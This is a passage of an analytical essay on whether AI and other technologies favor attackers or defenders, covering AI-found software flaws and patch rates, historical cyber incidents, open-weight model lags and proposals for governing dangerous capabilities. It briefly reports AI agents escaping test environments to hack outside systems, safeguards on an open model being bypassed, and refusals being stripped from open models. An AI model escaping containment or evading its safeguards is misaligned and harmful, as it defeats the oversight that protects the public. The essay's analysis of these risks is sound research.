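If the fears are right, clean indoor air would not end the danger. The threshold calculation assumes that people catch the disease from one another, but bacteria that multiplied in soil or animals would keep infecting people even without spread between them. RAND considers a similar scenario, an airborne pathogen that multiplies and persists in the environment, and analyzes safe zones and protective equipment as the defense. Shulman's *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* discusses growing food for people in safe zones in sealed greenhouses built to the standards of the most secure laboratories. With years of warning, some rich countries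 might protect themselves this way, but only with an effort on the scale of the Second World War. Other countries and most wild species would have no such protection.

This is why the scientists want to prevent mirror bacteria from existing at all. As with other dangerous inventions, preventing them is a weakest-link problem. It is fairly manageable at present because the work would take highly skilled teams years, and few laboratories could attempt it. More laboratories will be able to attempt it as the tools of biology improve.

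## Finding and repairing software flaws with AI

Every room needs its own air filter, but a programmer can copy a software repair to a billion machines at almost no cost, so one repair could protect everyone who uses the program. But first someone has to find the flaw, someone has to write the repair, and each machine has to install it. Developers often count these steps separately, which can show where the defense stalls. In 2026, AI made flaws much easier to find, but repairs came slowly.

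A flaw matters for security if an attacker could use it to steal data, take control of a machine or shut it down. A patch is a repair for a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about but the defenders do not. Most programs contain some open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. Many of the maintainers who look after this code are volunteers.

### When both sides search harder

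A tool that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask which side gains more when both put in more effort. They compare the problem to building a wall along a border. An invader can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as effective. In 1940, German forces went around the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

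Suppose a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them while the defender independently finds D. The defender has missed a share (N − D)/N of the flaws, so the expected number of zero-days is

A × (N − D) / N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds any given one with probability x, this becomes

100 × x × (1 − x)

About 9 flaws stay open to attack when x is 0.1. The number rises to 25 at 0.5, then falls to 9 at 0.9 and 1 at 0.99. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so a better tool mainly gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once defenders have found nearly every flaw, few remain for the attacker to find alone.

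An attacker may need only one flaw, however. If attacker and defender each have an independent 99 per cent chance of finding each of 100 flaws, the chance that the attacker finds none that the defender missed is 37 per cent, or (1 − 0.99 × 0.01)¹⁰⁰. Raising that chance to 90 per cent requires each side to find 99.9 per cent of the flaws.

The model assumes the two searches are independent. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. For example, if the searches always gave the same result for half the flaws, the number of open flaws at x = 0.5 would fall from 25 to about 12. The model also assumes nobody adds new flaws, which would help the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated search to favor defense in the long run only if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

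### Repairs that never reach the machine

The formula treats a flaw as closed once the defender has found it. In practice, the maintainer may not have written a patch, or the machine's owner may not have installed it. Let k be the chance that a flaw the defender finds ends with a working repair on a given machine. The average number of open flaws per machine is then

100 × x × (1 − kx)

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Open flaws if all repairs arrive | If 90 per cent arrive | If 50 per cent arrive |
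|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50 per cent | 25.0 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 90 per cent | 9.0 | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| 99 per cent | 1.0 | 10.8 | 50.0 |

Better searching never begins to favor the defense if half or fewer of the repairs arrive (k ≤ 1/2). The number of open flaws starts to fall only after x passes 1/(2k), which is then at least 1, and x cannot exceed 1.

Owners also vary widely around these averages. Suppose 90 per cent of machines install every repair and the rest install none. With x at 0.99, the first group has about one open flaw per machine and the second has 99. Releasing a patch also alerts attackers to the flaw, so an owner who delays installing it can be in more danger than before its release.

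### Project Glasswing

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at finding and exploiting flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. On 7 April, Anthropic gave defenders access first, through a program described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

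Eleven other organizations joined at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

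The early finds suggest that defenders had been working at a low x. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

After about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical severity. In June, Anthropic added 150 organizations, including companies in power, water and health care. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. By October, Anthropic said its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands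 Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Most of these are presumably in the partners' own products, and outsiders cannot check how many the partners have repaired.

### From 38,000 candidates to 629 patches

Open-source software gives a clearer view, because Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find there. Anthropic reported these figures for 2 November 2026:

| Step | Number |
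|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |
| Patches that users installed | Unknown |

Maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, or about 12 per cent. At the average pace since April, roughly 90 a month, patching the remaining 4,458 would take about four years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many reports are recent and patches lag behind reports. But Anthropic warns that the existing patches may not be widely installed, so the number of protected machines is unknown.

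VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, was more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs and notes that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains why Anthropic's total is higher, at 629. Anthropic's detailed ledger marks 217 flaws as fixed, while the total includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never answered the report. The total is therefore the better measure of repairs, though it is still small.

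The firms checked only 17 per cent of the candidate flaws and confirmed 94 per cent of those, but maintainers did not necessarily agree with all of the confirmed reports. Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used in a huge number of other products, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and not yet judged the other nine. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings as high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent.

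Checking a false alarm can take a volunteer hours, and handling a real flaw takes longer. In its first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. In effect, AI had shifted much of the work from finding flaws to checking and patching them, but the number of people doing that work had not grown.

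Companies that own their code patched flaws much faster than open-source maintainers did. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using a less powerful Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The companies had paid staff and could change their products without asking anyone, so they benefited from the models almost immediately.

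Anthropic has since shifted more of its support toward repair. Its OSS Scanner, launched in October, scans open-source projects for free at their request and suggests patches. Maintainers get the reports sooner, but nobody checks them first. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged the same month that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough.

### How long the head start lasted

Giving defenders a tool first can help even if attackers get it later, but the benefit lasts only if defenders use their head start to close flaws and keep improving. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and defenders find each one with probability y and attackers with probability x. If all repairs arrive, the expected number open to attack is 100 × x × (1 − y). When both probabilities are 0.1, 9 flaws are open. A better tool that raises only y to 0.5 cuts this to 5. If attackers then reach 0.5 too, the number rises to 25, but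 it stays at 5 if defenders have reached 0.9 by then.

The head start over other developers was short. On 30 April, about three weeks after Glasswing began, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). Ten attempts are too few to rank results this close. But Schneier pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already available to the public (*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

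In August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model designed for people to run on their own computers, though at first only trusted partners could use it. Z.ai said the model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It performed worse than Western models on some other security and coding tests. Even so, the announcement came only four months after Glasswing's launch, while most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched.

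A company that runs a model on its own servers can lengthen defenders' head start by restricting access. Anthropic's public models refuse most hacking-related requests, and its October program gives vetted security teams fewer restrictions. In one test of Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 hacking tasks for an ordinary user and 46 for a user with the most basic defensive access. They blocked none at the next tier, which includes authorized practice attacks. The restrictions can therefore stop honest defenders too, who must prove who they are before they get the strongest help.

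### A domain name that stopped an attack

One person can sometimes protect computers that nobody has patched. On 12 May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry began to spread between Windows computers, locking their files and demanding payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts and led hospitals and clinics to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments.

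Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, noticed that the software tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address for about $11, hoping to track the infection. It turned out that the software shut itself down whenever it received an answer from that address, so his purchase stopped most new infections from causing damage.

This was almost a perfect best-shot defense. Within hours, and for the price of a meal, one person protected strangers around the world without their consent or knowledge. But Hutchins could do this only because the attackers had made a mistake. If they had left out the check, he would have had no switch to use. He also could not unlock files that the software had already locked, or protect computers that could not reach the address.

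Microsoft had released a patch for the underlying flaw two months before the attack, but hundreds of thousands of machines were still unpatched.

### Cleaning computers by court order

A government can act on computers it does not own. In early 2021, hackers broke into tens of thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left malicious code that would let them return. Many owners removed it, but hundreds of American servers still had it weeks later. In April, the US Department of Justice announced that a federal court had allowed the FBI to delete the code without first asking the owners.

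The FBI removed the code but did not patch the flaw that had let the hackers in, so a server could still be hacked again the same way. It also did not search for other malicious software.

In January 2025, the department announced a larger operation against PlugX, a program that hackers backed by the Chinese government had used to spy on computers. French police and the security company Sekoia had found a way to send infected machines a command that made PlugX delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it would not damage other files, obtained warrants, and removed the program from about 4,258 American computers and networks.

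The FBI could reach these computers mainly because it had legal authority, though PlugX's own delete command also made the cleanup much easier. The warrants covered computers in the United States, so cleaning machines elsewhere required other governments to cooperate. A court decides whether one actor may use this technical tool on behalf of many others. The tool also works only after a break-in, when the hackers may already have stolen what they wanted.

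### Updates that need no decision

Automatic updates let a product's maker reach far more devices, and more regularly. When Microsoft, Apple or Google finds a flaw, it can send a patch straight to its customers' devices. Most owners agreed to this when they set up the device, and many never think about it again. Microsoft alone can reach more than a billion Windows devices.

In the formula, automatic updates bring k close to 1. They replace the billion separate decisions a defense would otherwise need with a decision by a single company, which is closer to a best-shot solution than anything in the earlier cases. Because the company owns the product, it can reach users without a court order or a mistake by the attacker.

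Updates that reach many machines at once can also spread a failure. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The affected customers had paid for protection and kept it up to date. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

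An attacker who takes over a software update channel can use it to distribute malicious code. In June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies through an update to their accounting software, then spread to multinational firms. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion.

A company can limit this danger by sending each update to a small share of machines first. If it starts with 1 per cent and stops at the first sign of trouble, a faulty update harms at most 1 per cent. The other 99 per cent stay exposed for longer to the flaw the update repairs. A delay of a few hours usually seems worth it, but that could change if AI lets attackers use newly announced flaws within minutes.

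### Languages that rule out a kind of flaw

Developers can also prevent flaws instead of racing to find them. In older programming languages such as C and C++, programmers have to make sure a program never reads or writes the wrong part of the computer's memory. Mistakes in doing this have long caused a large share of serious flaws. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Kotlin automatically check for most of these mistakes and prevent code that fails the checks from being built or run.

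Google began writing more of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in memory-safe languages. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of Android security flaws caused by memory errors fell from 223 to fewer than 50, and their share of all Android security flaws fell from 76 per cent to 24 per cent. In November 2025, Google reported that the share had dropped below 20 per cent for the first time.

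Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. Flaws are most common in new code, and old code becomes safer as people find and repair its mistakes. Google's engineers estimated that five-year-old code had about a seventh to a third as many flaws per line as new code. Writing new code in a safe language therefore prevents flaws where most of them would have appeared.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a safer programming language reduces N, the number of flaws to find. If 76 of 100 flaws were memory errors and the language prevented them all, 24 would remain, and nobody would have to install patches for the other 76. The number open to attack at x = 0.5 would fall from 25 to 6, even if defenders searched no harder.

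A program written in a memory-safe language can still have other flaws, such as letting the wrong person log in. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws it credits to Anthropic. Neither was a memory error, and they were in a website-publishing system and a file server.

Memory-safe languages are close to a purely technical defense, and Google could adopt them for its own code without anyone's agreement. But every other developer has to make the same choice, and rewriting old programs is expensive. According to TNW (2026), part of a $35 million fund that Anthropic announced in August will support designs that block whole classes of attack. Such grants could spread the benefit to open-source projects that many companies share.

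### Machines that miss the repair

The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by 26 researchers, warned that AI defenses might not reach everyone equally. People with old equipment or little money could remain exposed while large technology companies protected themselves. Glasswing has followed this pattern so far. All 12 launch organizations, including Anthropic, are based in the United States, and most are among the best-defended companies in the world.

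Old equipment is often the hardest to protect. A hospital scanner or a pump controller may last for decades, but its manufacturer may stop writing patches after a few years or go out of business. Operators also hesitate to shut down a working power station to install an update. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* that Anthropic concedes infrastructure is hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix.

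A manufacturer that can protect its customers can also stop protecting them. During the WannaCry attack, Microsoft made an exception and released a free patch for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting for most customers three years earlier. It ended regular free updates for Windows 10 in October 2025, when hundreds of millions of computers still used it. Microsoft offered a temporary extension, but if an owner misses it or cannot afford a new computer, the old one gradually accumulates known, unpatched flaws.

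Small firms may have automatic updates for their laptops but nobody to look after a specialized program or an old server. Poor governments face the same problem with hospitals, tax offices and power grids. Anthropic says it has offered its models and technical support to more than half of American states and to large infrastructure operators. Even with access to a model, a government without skilled staff would still need people to install repairs and replace equipment.

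Law can fill some of these gaps. Since September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. From December 2027, it will also require them to provide security updates for a product's expected life, generally at least five years. These rules will do little for machines that are already 20 years old, but they should help future buyers in Europe and perhaps elsewhere, since a company that writes a patch for one market can easily send it to others.

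### When the damage stays with the owner

Whether these gaps endanger everyone depends on how the attack spreads. A computer patched against a flaw resists attacks through it even if the computer next to it is unpatched, just as a ring dike protects its owner. If attackers lock the files of one small firm, that firm bears most of the loss. The total harm is the sum of such losses, so patching each additional machine helps.

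But computers also depend on one another. A patched computer is little use if the power station that supplies it has shut down, and a patient cannot see the doctor if the hospital's computers are down. Attackers can also use poorly protected machines to attack others. In these cases, when an owner is careless or cannot afford protection, other people suffer some of the harm.

Shared code is the clearest source of common danger. Billions of devices use the encryption library wolfSSL, and Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. The flaw exposed devices whose owners had never heard of wolfSSL. Because the code was shared, one small team could write the repair for all of them, although each manufacturer still had to include the new version in its products.

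No cyberattack has come close to Bostrom's threshold of devastation. To reach it, an attack would probably have to shut down essential services in many countries for a long time, or help someone use a more destructive weapon. Different operators use different equipment, which makes it harder for one attack to hit them all, though shared software and update systems weaken this protection.

### Does AI favor defenders yet?

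Defenders have several lasting advantages. They can scan a program before anyone else sees it and repair every flaw they find, whereas an attacker has to keep a flaw secret to keep using it. AI tools also seem to find many of the same flaws as other searchers. Between September and November, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck treats this increase as a failure, because Anthropic held many reports so long that someone else reported the flaws first. The increase is also a sign of overlap between independent searches, which favors the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

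It is also encouraging that only two of the 442 flaws were exploited, which suggests that the new discoveries have not caused a wave of break-ins. However, defenders found and announced all 442, often with a patch, so the count does not show how many flaws attackers have found with AI and kept secret.

AI may also be adding flaws as fast as it removes them. The Hacker News cites research by the security company Veracode in which about 44 per cent of AI coding tasks introduced a security risk. AI-written patches can introduce risks too, so someone has to check them. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) recounts how AI agents escaped from their test environments last summer and hacked into outside systems on their own. This shows that AI can already use the same skills for attack.

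CyberGym tests whether AI can find known flaws in real programs. The best models found fewer than 20 per cent of them at the start of 2025 and more than 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). As a rough estimate, if attackers and defenders both found flaws in other software at those rates, and every flaw the defenders found was patched, the number open to attack per 100 flaws would fall from 16 to about 13. If only 12 per cent of the flaws defenders found were patched, the share that maintainers have patched so far, the number would rise from about 20 to 76.

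These figures are not forecasts, because flaws that nobody has found may be harder to find than the ones in the test, the 12 per cent will probably rise, and most attackers search less thoroughly than Anthropic. But the calculation shows why the answer differs so much between products. Mozilla writes Firefox's patches itself and sends them to users automatically, so AI probably already gives it an advantage over attackers. A water company with 20-year-old controllers and no one to update them is probably worse off than before, because AI has made the controllers' flaws easier to find and they are no easier to repair.

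## Advanced AI in many hands

AI that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and so would AI that could do expert work in biology, chemistry or engineering. As long as only a few companies run such systems, those companies can refuse dangerous requests. If millions of people ran their own copies, anyone in the apocalyptic residual could have the equivalent of a research team. Researchers disagree about whether better defenses would then be enough, or whether governments would also have to control who gets the technology.

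### Time to coordinate

Much AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, a goal known as AI control or alignment. In *Handling destructive technology*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) thinks success would be very valuable, even though it would only be "delaying the inevitable" need for global coordination. People could use aligned AI to invent other destructive technologies, and the world would eventually need a way to stop everyone from using them.

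In a discussion with critics, Christiano sketched a rough model of what the delay is worth. Let P₁ be the chance that the world learns to coordinate before somebody builds an AI that would be catastrophic without a solution to the control problem. Let P₂ be the chance that it learns to coordinate before the next destructive technology after that. Solving AI control makes the difference only if coordination comes between the two, so it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by

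P₂ − P₁

If P₁ is 20 per cent and P₂ is 60 per cent, solving AI control adds 40 percentage points. If AI were the only destructive technology, solving AI control would add 80.

Christiano thinks that a world that reaches advanced AI without having coordinated has at least an even chance of coordinating before the next catastrophe, because AI could help people build better institutions as much as it helps them build weapons. One critic replied that this does not justify a chance anywhere near one half. If the chance were one in ten, P₂ would be 28 per cent and solving AI control would add only 8 percentage points. The critic has a point, because helping both equally does not by itself make coordination likely to come before catastrophe, and eight decades of nuclear weapons have not produced reliable global governance.

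Christiano imagined a form of coordination that doesn't require watching everyone, in which an authority controls only semiconductor plants, data centers and other advanced factories. Anyone who wanted to build a rival industry in secret would need hundreds of helpers, and police already watch for criminal groups of that size. This arrangement would be far less intrusive than Bostrom's Panopticon, but several readers still called it a dictatorship. Christiano answered that he was describing a possibility, not recommending it. The arrangement would work only as long as dangerous projects needed large installations.

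### What alignment leaves open

Nielsen argued in a 2025 talk that the main danger of AI is the power it gives its users, whether or not it ever escapes human control. He imagined a member of a doomsday cult asking a highly capable AI to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. A well-aligned system would refuse, but armies, open-source developers and people who value truth for its own sake would each draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge in a different place.

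Users can also remove the refusals. Nielsen cites Kevin Esvelt's finding that it cost only a few hundred dollars to modify an openly available model to give much more help with pandemic agents. Nielsen expects unrestricted systems to remain easier to build than restricted ones, because understanding the world is a clear technical goal while people have to keep negotiating what an AI may not reveal.

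He worries that AI will increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence". By the earlier arithmetic, if AI raised the number of people with the skill to attempt mass destruction from 10 million to 1 billion, the leak rate defenders could tolerate would fall a hundredfold.

Nielsen also thinks alignment research may make matters worse by making AI more profitable and so speeding up its development. Companies will fund the kinds of safety their customers want, but customers do not pay them to keep dangerous inventions from spreading.

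One reader answered that developers could train AI not to create technologies that human institutions can't handle. People have often recognized the dangers of such technologies early, as Szilard did with the nuclear chain reaction and biologists did with mirror bacteria. This is a good reply for an AI that keeps its original training, but it doesn't help with a copy that somebody has modified.

Another reader objected that defensive technologies only buy time, while an aligned AI far more capable than people could protect humanity permanently. The reader conceded that the AI would have to dissolve existing human institutions to do so, and that those institutions would resist. Such an AI would be acting as a government rather than as a defensive technology.

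### Which technologies to spread

The term defensive acceleration comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that protect people without giving a central authority power over them, including defenses against disease, cyberattacks and false information. One of his examples is Switzerland, where mountains make attack difficult and have helped a decentralized form of government survive. If technology could make everyone similarly hard to attack, people would have less need of a powerful protector.

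Buterin does not rely entirely on this. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless international bodies authorized them every week. This plan would require nearly every important chip manufacturer to build in the control, and the relevant governments to agree on who held it.

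In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose spreading technologies that favor defense but withholding those that favor attack and could cause a catastrophe. They think AI gives attackers the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure. To keep the most dangerous systems from terrorists, they want governments to track advanced AI chips, as they track material for nuclear bombs, and companies to guard the files that contain their models.

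This rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI than to an air filter. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the same system can favor attack in one field and defense in another. They also expect attackers to have a natural advantage, because exploiting one weakness usually takes less coordination than defending against every attack. Withholding a system would deny it to both attackers and defenders, and would work only if every developer able to build one withheld it too.

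*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* objects that deterrence would not stop some attackers, such as suicide terrorists, so defenders would need an effective defense against each weapon such attackers might use. Suppose there are five kinds of weapon, and the chance that a good enough defense is ready in time is 90 per cent for each. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five defenses are ready in time is 59 per cent. With ten kinds, it is 35 per cent.

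A supporter of defensive acceleration could answer that four defenses are better than none. If each undefended weapon carried an independent 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, stopping four of the five would cut the total risk from 41 to 10 per cent. But this assumes attackers do not change their plans. If they can switch to the weapon with no defense, as the German army went around the Maginot Line, stopping four may achieve much less. AI makes switching easier because a group no longer needs its own expert in each field.

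Protection can also make an attack more tempting. A government might have a contagious weapon that it dares not use because the disease would spread to its own people. If it gave them air filters and respirators while its enemy had none, it would have less reason to hold back. Equipping both countries would protect both, so it matters who gets the equipment as well as who invents it.

Bernardi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), expect control over developers to become less practical as a given AI becomes cheaper to build and more developers can afford it. They want societies to prepare to avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them and remedy the damage. In an engineered pandemic, for example, DNA screening could prevent some attacks, clean air could slow the spread and vaccines could help end it, so no single defense is indispensable. But adaptation depends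 on institutions as much as on technology, because somebody has to persuade suppliers to screen orders, inspect buildings and deliver vaccines.

### Does the balance really change?

Tabarrok argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) that history gives little reason to expect AI to favor attackers. Weapons have changed greatly since 1400, but the share of people who die in wars has shown no clear trend. Computers and biological tools have also become much cheaper without causing a matching rise in destruction. Tabarrok thinks this is because attackers and defenders usually get the same technologies, so their gains tend to cancel out.

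This is useful evidence against the idea that every powerful new tool favors attackers, but it is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, there would still be a 45 per cent chance of seeing none in 80 years. A record of 80 safe years is therefore only weak evidence that there is no risk rather than a small one.

Deaths are also a poor measure of how easy it is to defend against a weapon. Nuclear missiles gave attackers a huge advantage that no defense has yet removed, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Governments have feared retaliation and have kept bomb material away from most other people. Neither protection would work against someone who does not fear death and can make the weapon from things anyone can buy.

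Tabarrok's explanation also depends on both sides adopting the new technology at about the same speed. When a defense needs millions of people to install something, an attacker who needs only one copy of a tool will usually be ready first.

### Plotters have to stay hidden

After the IRA tried to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in Brighton in 1984, it warned that it needed to be lucky only once, while its targets would always have to be lucky. In 2009, the security specialist Richard Bejtlich argued that the reverse is true in computer networks, where an intruder has to stay hidden the whole time and the defender needs to notice only one sign of the intrusion. David Bianco, another specialist, called this the attacker's dilemma. In 2026, a researcher in AI governance applied the idea to conflicts in general and argued that societies can deter attacks by making detection likely and punishment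 credible.

If a plot involves m people and each has an independent chance d of giving it away, it stays secret with probability

(1 − d)ᵐ

A plot involving 20 people, each with a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, has a 36 per cent chance of staying secret. If AI did the work of 19 of them, that chance would rise to 95 per cent. An AI company might notice what the remaining person was asking for, but not if the model ran on that person's own computer. AI could therefore weaken one of the best protections societies have against large conspiracies.

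Detection can also deter. Suppose an attacker would gain G from success and lose L if caught, and the chance of being caught is ε. Attacking is a bad bet if

ε × L > (1 − ε) × G

If the loss is nine times the gain, a chance of detection above 10 per cent is enough to deter an attacker. For someone who does not mind dying, the loss may be close to zero, in which case no realistic chance of detection will deter them. An arrest before the attack can still stop such a person, as DNA screening can.

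A critic replied that the argument would fail if someone had a superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The argument assumes that the victims would survive the first attack, could punish the attacker, and could monitor everywhere an attacker might prepare. A superintelligence would not need accomplices who might talk. It could also invent weapons that nobody was looking for and build them underground or in space. The critic conceded that the attacker's dilemma might hold for longer if less powerful AIs helped governments enforce an agreement not to build superintelligence.

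### How long before anyone can download it?

A new capability usually appears first in a closed model, which runs on its developer's servers. The developer can refuse requests, look for signs of misuse and cut off customers. Some months later, another developer matches that capability with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run. Rivals catch up partly because training methods improve and partly because they can learn from the leading models' answers. Once an open-weight model is released, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it.

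In the latest general measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the current best open model. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for the best open model overall, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon Ergo. The lag grows every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi was only 64 days behind at its release. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months between January and May.

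Open-weight models are further behind at hacking. In October, Barry estimated the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the lag has broadly held since July. Kimi's developer released the model's weights in November, five months after the release of Claude Mythos 5, the closed model it matched in AISI's tests.

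Safeguards on an open model may offer little protection even before anyone modifies it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around that model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer. They acknowledge that the model can also help defenders.

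All these lags start from the public release of a closed model. Developers have their best models before release, so a company can give defenders more time by sharing one with them privately. None of the measurements shows how long open models would take to match a closed model at making biological weapons, and that lag could be shorter or longer.

### One month for a repair, five years for a building

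Suppose open-weight models match a dangerous capability L months after it first appears, and defenders need T months from that first appearance to put their protection in place. If T is longer than L, people remain exposed for

T − L

months. With a six-month lag, a software repair that every owner installs within one month arrives five months early. Refitting a country's buildings with clean-air equipment over five years would leave 54 months of exposure.

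If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 1 per cent in each exposed month, and the equipment gave no protection until the last building had it, the total risk over those 54 months would be 42 per cent. If each new installation reduced the risk in proportion, the total would be about 22 per cent. The monthly figure is invented, but it allows a comparison between two ways of reducing the danger, again assuming that protection comes only at the end:

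| Lag before open models catch up | Time to refit buildings | Months exposed | Chance of a catastrophic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60 months | 54 | 42 per cent |
| 12 months | 60 months | 48 | 38 per cent |
| 6 months | 30 months | 24 | 21 per cent |

Doubling the lag reduces the risk only slightly, while doubling the speed of installation halves it. Withholding a dangerous model for another six months could therefore greatly help protect software, but it would do little for defenses that take years to install.

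Nielsen observes that societies usually allow innovation and deal with problems as they arise. He thinks this works well for most technologies and will keep working for AI in the short term. The approach works when people can respond faster than the danger spreads. When the response is slower, they have to begin before they see the threat. Air filters and respirators make this possible because they also work against unknown pathogens. A country that began its five-year refit 54 months before a dangerous capability appeared would finish just as open models caught up. It would pay for most of the work while the danger was still hypothetical.

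### An AI that knows only science

AI could also speed up the invention of defenses. Evan Hubinger described one way to get this help more safely in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a "STEM AI" only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. An AI that knew very little about people would be less able to deceive or manipulate them.

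If it worked, such a system could supply the best-shot part of many defenses. One laboratory could use it to design a cheaper respirator, a more efficient ultraviolet lamp or a vaccine that keeps without refrigeration, and publish the design for everyone. Better designs can also make people more willing to take part, as freeze-dried vaccine and the forked needle did for smallpox, and as the new reactor fuels did for universities that wanted to keep their reactors.

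Adoption would still depend on people, and an AI trained to know nothing about human beings could not have planned the conversations that persuaded the man in northern Nigeria to accept the polio vaccine. Hubinger recognized that the restriction would make the system much less useful for work that involves understanding people. Christiano's hope that AI will improve coordination would therefore depend mostly on other systems, which bring back the risk of manipulation.

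The AI could help secure consent by making agreements easier to check. It might design sensors that detect a secret laboratory without revealing a company's legitimate research, or the privacy-protecting surveillance that Nielsen and Bostrom hope for. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AI monitors and wiping their memories. Such designs might persuade a government that fears spying to agree, but not one that wants the weapon for itself.

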